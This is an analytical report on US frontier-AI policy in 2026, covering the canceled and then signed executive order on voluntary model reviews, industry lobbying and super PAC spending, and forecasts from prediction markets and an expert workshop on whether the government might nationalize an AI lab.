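On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the next afternoon. Officials had spent weeks drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity, with substantial input from the industry. Most of it concerned the government's own defenses. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a leaked draft under which the civilian cybersecurity agency would issue binding directives on federal networks, the personnel office would hire more specialists, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse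 for finding and fixing software flaws. One section set up the voluntary 90-day window for reviewing new models.

About three hours before the ceremony, the White House canceled it. Some executives were already in the air.

David Sacks's role is the best documented. He was no longer formally Trump's AI adviser, but officials briefed him on the order that week, and he told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window. He began raising concerns on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling even his own staff and "derailed it", according to a senior White House official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

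According to the Washington Post's account, relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, Sacks and the executives who called warned that companies would feel they had to get clearance whatever the draft order said. Sacks added that reviews could delay minor updates and that a later president could use the system against the industry. Officials replied that the draft covered only frontier models and that the order wouldn't bind a later president anyway. The second reply doesn't fully address Sacks's concern, because the next president would inherit the staff and the tests.

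Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less clear. Both the Post and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) report that they spoke to Trump before he canceled. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after deciding, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The reports rely on anonymous sources and the denials come from interested parties, so the timing of the calls remains disputed. Semafor reports that the objectors also had sympathizers in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office.

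Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation". It was also awkward that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all planning to send lower-ranking executives instead of their CEOs.

### What changed in twelve days

AI companies were divided over the draft from the start. OpenAI supported its outline. Other companies wanted a 14-day window, and some wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The version officials showed the industry two days before the ceremony already gave the NSA the final say over which models counted.

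WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked on reviving the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on June 1, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the text that night, believing that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, and signed it the next day. Apart from that window, little of substance in the order had changed.

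The window shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30, about four-fifths of the way to the 14 days that some companies wanted. The industry did well on that point, but it didn't get everything.

On May 21 the officials who wanted the order got a result they had opposed, and so did OpenAI. By that test, one part of the industry had captured the decision, but the result lasted only twelve days. By June 2 Sacks had to accept an order he had talked Trump out of, and the officials settled for a third of the time they had asked for. That outcome is closer to fusion, although two White House factions did much of the bargaining.

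Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory, but neither version required it. Reporters covered a dispute over how long the voluntary window should be, and by then licensing was already out of consideration. Industry pressure may explain that, but so may Trump's own dislike of regulation, and it is impossible to separate the two when a president and an industry agree.

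Frazier and Rozenshtein warned after the cancellation that without a settled process, the government would get access to models through back channels, and that a White House under pressure would overreach after a scare. Seventeen days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic his order on Fable. Signing the June 2 order in May probably wouldn't have prevented this, since it was already in force when Lutnick acted. But the episode suggests that companies that fend off general rules can still face improvised ones.

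### Lobbying and election money

Two of the three men who reportedly called Trump run companies that also lobby in the ordinary way. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The older technology companies still spend the most. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

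Lobbying spending is growing faster at the newer companies. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000 (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, for a total of $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, gives a total of $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting methods.

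In the second quarter, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid 324 lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress.

It is hard to show that this lobbying had much effect. Anthropic's spending rose sharply in the year when the Pentagon blacklisted it and the Commerce Department took its best models off the market. A company may lobby because it has influence or because it has discovered that it has little.

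Election spending was far larger. Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, dominated AI election spending. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The rows overlap because some of the donors also fund Leading the Future.

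| Spender | 2026 cycle | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 won, with two races uncalled at the time |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million, about $224 million of it in Texas | Republicans lost nearly every statewide race in Texas |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million, mainly to Republicans | Republicans lost both houses of Congress |
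| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million, mainly to Republicans | The same |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its clearest victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, author of New York's RAISE Act, in a June Democratic primary for a House seat. The network spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses election filings to put their combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

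The win also hurt the super PAC's fundraising. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Two committees tied to Leading the Future put $4.8 million of late spending behind Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect, who then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

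Three days after the election, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the administration had called off an event with two of its closest allies in the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters had said that AI would do society more harm than good. Donations can pay for advertisements and perhaps secure a phone call, but a politician who expects to lose votes over AI has a reason to keep the donor at a distance.

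### People who cross over

Several officials who make AI policy came from the industry or its investors. Sacks was a venture capitalist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for the labs. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force was managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Sriram Krishnan left the same firm to advise the White House on AI. Musk led the administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025 while running xAI.

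Others moved from government to AI companies. Former Pentagon and NSA leaders joined OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on adopting new technology. As reserve officers they take orders from the Army, but it recruited them for their advice, and three of them worked full-time for companies with an interest in military sales. OpenAI received its first Pentagon contract three days after the commissions, too soon for them to have caused it.

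Such posts matter less than access to the president. Sacks had no formal AI job when he stopped the May order, and the industry veterans on the Super Intelligence Force didn't prevent it from demanding that labs disclose incidents immediately. Trump also gave advisory roles to Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, says the White House stepped in to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a July Senate hearing on child safety. That would be a favor, though it concerned social media more than frontier models.

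### When companies are surprised, or want opposite things

AI companies do not control the government's plans for them, and do not always know about those plans in advance. On June 5, Trump announced that he would soon meet "all the big" AI firms about taking shares in them, an idea one lab had pitched. *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*, published by NOTUS, cites three people familiar with the matter who said the firms' leaders learned about the meeting from his remarks. By the following Monday afternoon, the White House had still given no date or place.

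The companies also work against each other. Anthropic supports tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia has campaigned to loosen them. Nvidia won permission to seek licenses for the H200. OpenAI favored the May order, and its president was funding the network that opposes strict rules. Semafor reports that OpenAI was also pushing for state regulation with White House approval, despite Trump's order threatening states whose AI laws he dislikes. If so, OpenAI had obtained an informal exception that did not appear in the published policy.

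The two election networks also disagree over whether a single national system should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Several large technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip that ban from a budget bill. The industry got Trump's weaker executive order instead.

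### Who asked for binding rules, and who stopped them?

Anthropic made the clearest requests of 2026. In June it asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, and in November Amodei asked for government authority over training too. OpenAI made narrower requests, lobbying Congress and the administration on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, and on frameworks for overseeing safety. By early December Congress had passed no law granting any of these requests, and the companies had only the White House Accord.

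Anthropic wanted a binding law and got a voluntary pledge, a result it had opposed, so the government was not doing the company's bidding. Officials imposed nothing, so they were not commanding the labs either. The outcome left the labs with more autonomy than Anthropic had asked for, and it suited Trump, Sacks and the donors behind Leading the Future.

One objection is that a company can ask for rules it doesn't expect to get, and so earn a reputation for responsibility without having to follow them. Anthropic has backed its requests with about $2 million a quarter in lobbying and millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the donation went to elections. Those sums are small for a company of its size. Stronger evidence of its sincerity is that it kept its two limits on military use even though this lost it business, but that doesn't refute Sacks's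 charge of regulatory capture.

Congress's inaction is also poor evidence that the industry controls it. A bill needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who won't veto it, so a minority can block most bills. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote requirement. This helps companies that want no new federal duties, because Anthropic has to build a coalition to change the status quo. Those companies face the same obstacle when they want a federal law to override state laws.

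Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and several members-elect won with Public First's help, including legislators who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California. If they pass a law that Anthropic supports and Meta and Andreessen Horowitz oppose, critics and supporters will disagree about whether it is capture or regulation. One useful test would be whether the law binds Anthropic in ways Amodei didn't propose.

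## What odds do forecasters and prediction markets give to nationalization?

Congress may pass new rules for the labs in 2027, or a frightened White House may go further and take one over. Several groups of forecasters have estimated the chance of a takeover, and their answers range from 4 to 78 percent. Most of that spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded, and much of the rest from how few people answered them.

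Many of the odds come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents is usually read as a 40 percent chance. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads prices this way in liquid markets, meaning those with plenty of trading, but the markets on nationalization have very little trading.

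Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Metaculus has no trading: people submit probabilities and the site combines them.

### The published odds

Since August 2023, Manifold has had a market on whether the government will nationalize a top American AI lab by 2030. Traders put the chance at 42 percent in early 2025, a figure shown beside a smaller market, Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. By mid-June 2026 the chance had risen to 65 percent, according to *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* on CoinRithm, a site that republishes odds. The timing may have affected the odds, because Claude Fable 5 was unavailable that week. The same page listed a bet on whether Americans would get it back before June 20.

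Kalshi's question is about control, not nationalization. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded its odds at 37 percent on March 18, and Octagon AI, another market tracker, showed 40 percent in June. Two other questions separate soft nationalization from hard: Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and a community-created version on Metaculus, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024).

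Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* concerns only the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Two sources track market odds of a federal stake in OpenAI. Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* follows a Polymarket contract, and Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) describes a similar contract on an unnamed exchange. The only structured study is *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

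| Platform | Question | What makes it a Yes | Date | Odds | People or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030? | CoinRithm lists no criteria | Early 2025; June 2026 | 42%; 65% | 39 forecasters in June 2026 |
| Kalshi | Will the US government take control of any AI company or project before 2030? | The government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project | March 2026; June 2026 | 37%; 40% | 419 contracts by June |
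| Manifold | Will any frontier AI company be nationalized? | The question's own definitions of soft and hard, by January 1, 2030 | September 2025 | 78% soft, 47% hard | 9 traders |
| Metaculus community | The same | The same two categories, before January 1, 2030 | November 2025 | 75% soft, 40% hard | 2 forecasters |
| Manifold | By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US? | Leading news networks or the government call it nationalization, or a federal project becomes the leading lab | Early 2025 | 31% for 2030 | 3 traders |
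| Metaculus | Will the developer of the first AGI be part of a nationalized organization? | No deadline | December 31, 2024 | 12% | 69 forecasters |
| Polymarket | Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI? | Credible reports agree that it has, by December 31, 2026 | May 18, 2026 | 13% | $3,000 of open orders |
| Not named | Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027? (OpenAI) | The government holds shares by December 31, 2026 | June 2026 | 64% | Not given |
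| Expert workshop | Will a government-led project build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold? | The government controls training and gets the model | 2025 | 34% | 11 participants |

The latest odds on nationalization found for this report are from June 2026, before the September court ruling for the Pentagon, the White House Accord and the Democrats' victory in November.

### What would count as control?

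Kalshi's market isn't limited to frontier labs. If the Pentagon took over running one small drone-software startup, the market should resolve Yes, even if nothing changed at OpenAI or Google. But the government must run the company or project, so owning shares, as it does in Intel, wouldn't be enough. On a natural reading, the order that took Fable off the market wouldn't count either, because Howard Lutnick decided who could use the model but never managed Anthropic.

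The outcome of Manifold's by-year market can depend on whether news networks use the word "nationalization". Its rules also exclude government ties that only resemble those with military contractors. The market would therefore resolve No under the contractor-like arrangement that the Cairo Review analysis describes as most likely, even if the government ended up deciding how the models were used.

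This helps explain the 31-point gap between soft and hard nationalization on Manifold. Traders thought more government control was very likely and gave a takeover roughly even odds. The 78 percent figure is for soft nationalization, a much milder outcome than a takeover, so quoting it as the chance of nationalization is misleading.

The 12 percent forecast on Metaculus is for a narrower question. The answer would still be No even if the government took over OpenAI the year after Google built the first AGI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite another Metaculus forecast, also from before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, that gave a similar 13 percent chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI".

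### Thin trading

Kalshi traders bet real money, but they have put very little into this question. Each contract pays $1, so the 419 contracts traded by June had at most $419 at stake. At 40 cents each, the Yes side would have cost about $168. A Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's share sale had drawn $6 million by October 28, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

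With so little money at stake, one person can move the price. On April 16 the Kalshi price fell from 43 cents to 34, and two days later it went back to 43. No news about nationalization explains either move.

Manifold has a similar problem because its users bet play money, which gives them less reason to correct a careless price. In January 2025, Manifold had soft nationalization at 78 percent and hard at 45, with seven traders. Eight months later the figures were 78 and 47, with nine traders. In between, the White House had published the AI Action Plan, the Pentagon had signed contracts with four labs and the government had taken its stake in Intel. The prices probably barely moved because few traders came back to look, though the traders may have thought none of these events mattered.

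The prices for individual companies fit together badly too. On Manifold, the odds of hard nationalization were 21 percent for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic, 19 for Google DeepMind, 30 for xAI and 39 for any other frontier company. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (0.79 × 0.75 × 0.81 × 0.70 × 0.61) ≈ 80 percent

Traders put the probability at 47%. That makes sense if they expected the government to take over either several labs at once, as in a Manhattan Project, or none. The nine traders were also using play money and may not have compared the prices.

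Markets with more money in them have done better on questions about the government and AI, but they have also made mistakes. After the Pentagon announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, traders gave the designation a 28 percent chance of lasting, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A contract tracking Anthropic's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. The traders were right about the company, which was heading for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion by October, according to Reuters. They were too confident that the courts would block the designation, since one of the two designations was still in force in December.

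Election market odds can also be unreliable. HR NEWS reports that the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog and advocacy group, studied Kalshi's odds on 645 primary contests and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30 percent more often than the prices implied. One study from such a group doesn't settle the matter, but those markets had far more traders than any market on nationalization, so nationalization odds may be even less reliable.

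### Money tied up until 2030

A market price can stay wrong when traders must wait a long time to be paid. Kalshi matches Yes buyers with No buyers and holds both sides' money in escrow, as Panero explains in *The Casinoification of Our Culture*. Someone who bought a contract on government control in mid-2026 may have to wait three and a half years to be paid.

In June a Yes cost 40 cents and a No cost 62. If a safe bond pays 4 percent a year, 62 cents in bonds grows to about 71 cents over three and a half years. A No is therefore worth buying only for someone who thinks the chance of no takeover is at least 71 percent, which puts the chance of a takeover below 29 percent. Forty cents grows to about 46, so a Yes is worth buying only for someone who puts the chance of a takeover above 46 percent.

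Anyone who puts the probability between 29 and 46 percent would expect to earn more from the bond than from the contract. So the price could stay at 40 even if every informed person thought the probability was 30 percent. Kalshi has in the past paid interest on money in open positions, which narrows this range. If that interest matched the bond's, the range would shrink to the gap between the two prices, 38 to 40 percent, before fees.

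Manifold's users bet play money, so they don't give up bond interest. But they still tie up a limited supply that they could bet on questions that resolve sooner.

### What does 40 percent by 2030 mean for one year?

If 40 percent is the right figure, there is a 60 percent chance that the government takes over no AI company between mid-2026 and the end of 2029. To turn this into a yearly chance, call the chance of a takeover in any one year *h* and assume it stays the same throughout. The chance of getting through all three and a half years without a takeover is then (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself 3.5 times:

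(1 − *h*)^3.5 = 0.60

1 − *h* = 0.60^(1/3.5) ≈ 0.864

*h* ≈ 13.6 percent a year

Dividing 40 by 3.5 gives 11.4, which is too low because a takeover can only happen in a later year if it hasn't happened already.

The calculation assumes that the price is the true probability, which is doubtful because trading is thin. It also assumes that the risk is steady. Someone who expects AI to become much more dangerous or valuable would put more of the risk in later years. The table compares a steady risk with one that doubles each year. Each figure is the chance of a takeover in that period if none has happened before, and both versions give a 40 percent total chance by 2030.

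| Period | Steady risk | Risk that doubles each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2026 | 7% | 2% |
| 2027 | 14% | 7% |
| 2028 | 14% | 13% |
| 2029 | 14% | 25% |

The uneventful second half of 2026 is only weak evidence against the 40 percent estimate, because a steady risk would have left a 93 percent chance of nothing happening by December. The odds should still have fallen slightly as time ran down, to about 36 percent by early December, unless news pushed them back up.

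The same method helps compare Kalshi with Manifold. Manifold's market on a top lab runs until the end of 2030, a year longer than Kalshi's. Its 65 percent works out to about 21 percent a year, which would give about 56 percent by Kalshi's deadline. The extra year therefore accounts for 9 of the 25 points between the two platforms. The other 16 are harder to explain by wording, because Kalshi's "any AI company or project" should be easier to satisfy than Manifold's "a top US AI lab". Unless Manifold's traders were counting softer forms of control, at least one of the two prices was probably wrong.

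### Did June's talk of stakes move prices for long?

On May 18, 2026, a Yes share on a federal stake in OpenAI cost 13 cents on Polymarket. There had been no trades in the previous day, and Orrery warned that small orders could move the price. In the first week of June, Senator Sanders and Trump both spoke in favor of public stakes in the labs, as Sam Altman already had. The odds for OpenAI in the contract Prediction Hunt followed rose from 18 percent to 64 percent in three days.

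Legal and timing obstacles remained despite the change in politics. Prediction Hunt pointed out that a deal would probably need legal authority from Congress and would have to be complete within seven months. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed in July, worth about $42.6 billion, might also have needed an act of Congress (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*).

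No later price for either contract has surfaced, so it is unclear how quickly the jump faded. The government had announced no stake by early December, and anyone who bought at 64 cents and still holds the contract will lose the full amount unless a deal closes by December 31. An event with a 64 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three, so the lack of a deal wouldn't prove the price was unreasonable, though it would fit the simpler explanation that traders took three people's enthusiasm as a sign that a deal was close.

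We found no prediction market odds on the federal government taking a stake in Anthropic. A deal for a stake in OpenAI would settle the contracts on federal stakes, but not Kalshi's question about government control.

### The expert workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked a more careful question, about who would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, which they call AIR-10. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced which.

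They count a project as government-led only if the government decides whether and when to start or stop developing the model, and also acquires the finished model and can use its copy as it sees fit. The government must therefore control both the training and use layers.

They give two examples that fail. In the first, a company reports to the White House every day and the president could stop its training run but doesn't, and the company releases the model itself. In the second, the law makes a company hand over a copy of any model with military value, but the government has no part in training it. In November, Dario Amodei asked for a power to block training, which on its own would resemble the first example.

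Eleven people took part in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. The organizers followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's and revise them. Unlike classic Delphi, IDEA doesn't require the group to agree. The workshop went as follows:

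1. A professional forecaster trained the participants in putting numbers on uncertain events.
2. Participants entered their own probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's.
3. The organizers revealed all the forecasts under pseudonyms, and participants could change theirs.
4. Participants saw data on 35 past American innovations and could change their forecasts again.
5. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion, and everyone gave a final forecast.

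Participants had to assume that someone would develop AIR-10 in the United States by the end of 2035, and they gave an average probability of 34 percent that a government-led project would build it. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Each participant also gave a 90 percent interval for the answer of a perfectly informed, perfectly rational forecaster, and the average interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

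| How the government would lead | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| It coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| One private lab builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it (nationalization) | 4% |
| The government legally compels a private lab to build it | 3% |

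Only 4 of the 34 points are for nationalization in the usual sense, or 7 if we add legal compulsion. The 4 percent somewhat understates the chance of a takeover of any kind, because the first row would include a project that combined a nationalized lab with others. Even so, participants mostly expected the government to lead by agreement. They thought officials would prefer less coercive methods that let them draw on a wide range of private talent.

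If the government threatens a company until it signs a contract, the study still counts the project as voluntary contracting, not compulsion. That would have applied if Anthropic had given in to Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026. The project wouldn't have counted as government-led either, because the Pentagon was asking for wider use of Claude, not for a say over when Anthropic trains its models.

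If the government did lead, participants saw a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge and a 54 percent chance that a civilian department such as Energy would be.

The main arguments for a government project were national security, especially the threat of a Chinese lead, and the government's record of driving ambitious technology. The arguments against were pro-market politics, the government's lack of expertise and the difficulty of getting large sums from Congress. Participants also noted that AIR-10 might arrive quickly and with little visible sign, because the tenfold speedup would happen inside a company's research department, leaving officials too little time to launch a project.

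Discussion barely changed anyone's mind, and initial forecasts explained 90 percent of the variation in the final ones. The wide intervals suggest this was because the participants had no shared evidence that could settle the question, rather than because they had already thought hard about it.

The 34 percent assumes that someone builds AIR-10 in the United States by 2035, so it can't be compared directly with the market prices. If the chance of that is 50 percent, the chance of a government-led project building it by then is 0.5 × 34 = 17 percent. The participants also made their forecasts before the events of 2026, which might have raised or lowered their estimates. The Pentagon showed that it was willing to threaten a lab, which could raise them, but it also found other suppliers within months, which could lower them.

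### What do past technologies suggest?

Participants used data on past innovations to set a base rate, meaning how often the government has led the development of technologies like AI. That starting point depends on which past technologies AI most resembles.

| Group of past American technologies | Share the government led |
| --- | --- |
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1 percent of GDP | 78% |
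| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, used across the economy | 40% |
| Earlier advances in AI | 23% |

A simple statistical model that weighted all five groups equally gave 59 percent for AIR-10, with an interval from 21 to 88 percent. Participants saw this figure, but their final forecast was 25 points lower.

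They had good reason to. The megaproject figure is high partly because only the government could pay for such projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $33 billion in today's money, and Anthropic raised more than twice that in a single share sale. Past AI developments are the only one of the five groups from the same industry, and they have the lowest share. That figure is also an imperfect guide, because private labs made those advances when AI was cheaper and mattered less to national security.

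A separate count covers 27.5 important technologies developed between 1880 and 2023, using data Anderson-Samways collected earlier. (The decimal comes from splitting credit for technologies that several parties developed.) The US government controlled 7.7 of them, or 28 percent, if control means making at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment.

In the data, the government controlled 35 percent of the technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, but only 19 percent of those from other years. It controlled 38 percent of the technologies that cost over a billion dollars in today's terms and 24 percent of the rest. Rivalry with China and the cost of training would therefore raise the estimate for AI above 28 percent. Counting each of the expensive technologies three times gives 31 percent.

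A few coding choices change these numbers a lot. The data set treats the airplane as privately controlled, which is true of the Wright brothers but not of the companies that built warplanes in the Second World War. It also treats the decoding of the human genome as privately controlled, although the federal government started and largely funded the Human Genome Project. Recoding both cases would raise the base rate from 28 to 35 percent. The list also leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. The expensive group has only eight cases, so recoding one moves its share by 12.5 percentage points.

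The airplane also shows a problem with the question. The government didn't control its invention, but later became the industry's most important customer. A base rate for who built the first version of a technology doesn't measure who has more power over it twenty years later.

### Is Aschenbrenner's forecast on course?

In a June 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. His definition of AGI was close to AIR-10, a system that compresses a decade of progress in AI algorithms into less than a year. He thought the project could be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government rather than a nationalized company. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on more than 100 interviews, Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before his essay brought it into the mainstream. After the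 essay, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

The government had announced no such project by early December 2026. The Genesis Mission comes closest in form, but it doesn't develop frontier models, and the Super Intelligence Force has no laboratory.

Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become much more involved. They test models for hacking ability before launch and have ordered one off the market. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that in June 2026 the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners (Ziady). But these powers apply to finished models, while his forecast is about who runs the research.

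Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a related forecast with a nearer deadline. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in 2025 that by 2027 the government would have a close partnership with the leading developer, including control over key training and deployment decisions. The prediction about deployment has partly come true, through government orders and requests. Nothing on the public record shows federal control over training.

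Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to the end of 2028, so it hasn't been proved wrong. If Kalshi's 40 percent is right and the risk is steady, the chance of a takeover between early December 2026 and the end of 2028 is about 26 percent. That is only a rough guide to the odds that his prediction comes true, because Kalshi's contract would also pay out if the government took over a minor startup, and might not pay out if companies willingly joined a new federal project.

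His window also falls entirely within Trump's term, which ends on January 20, 2029, and Trump told TIME in September that he wouldn't nationalize the frontier labs. A joint venture would conflict less with that promise than a takeover would. But Trump has reversed himself on AI before, most quickly in June, when he signed the order he had refused to sign twelve days earlier.
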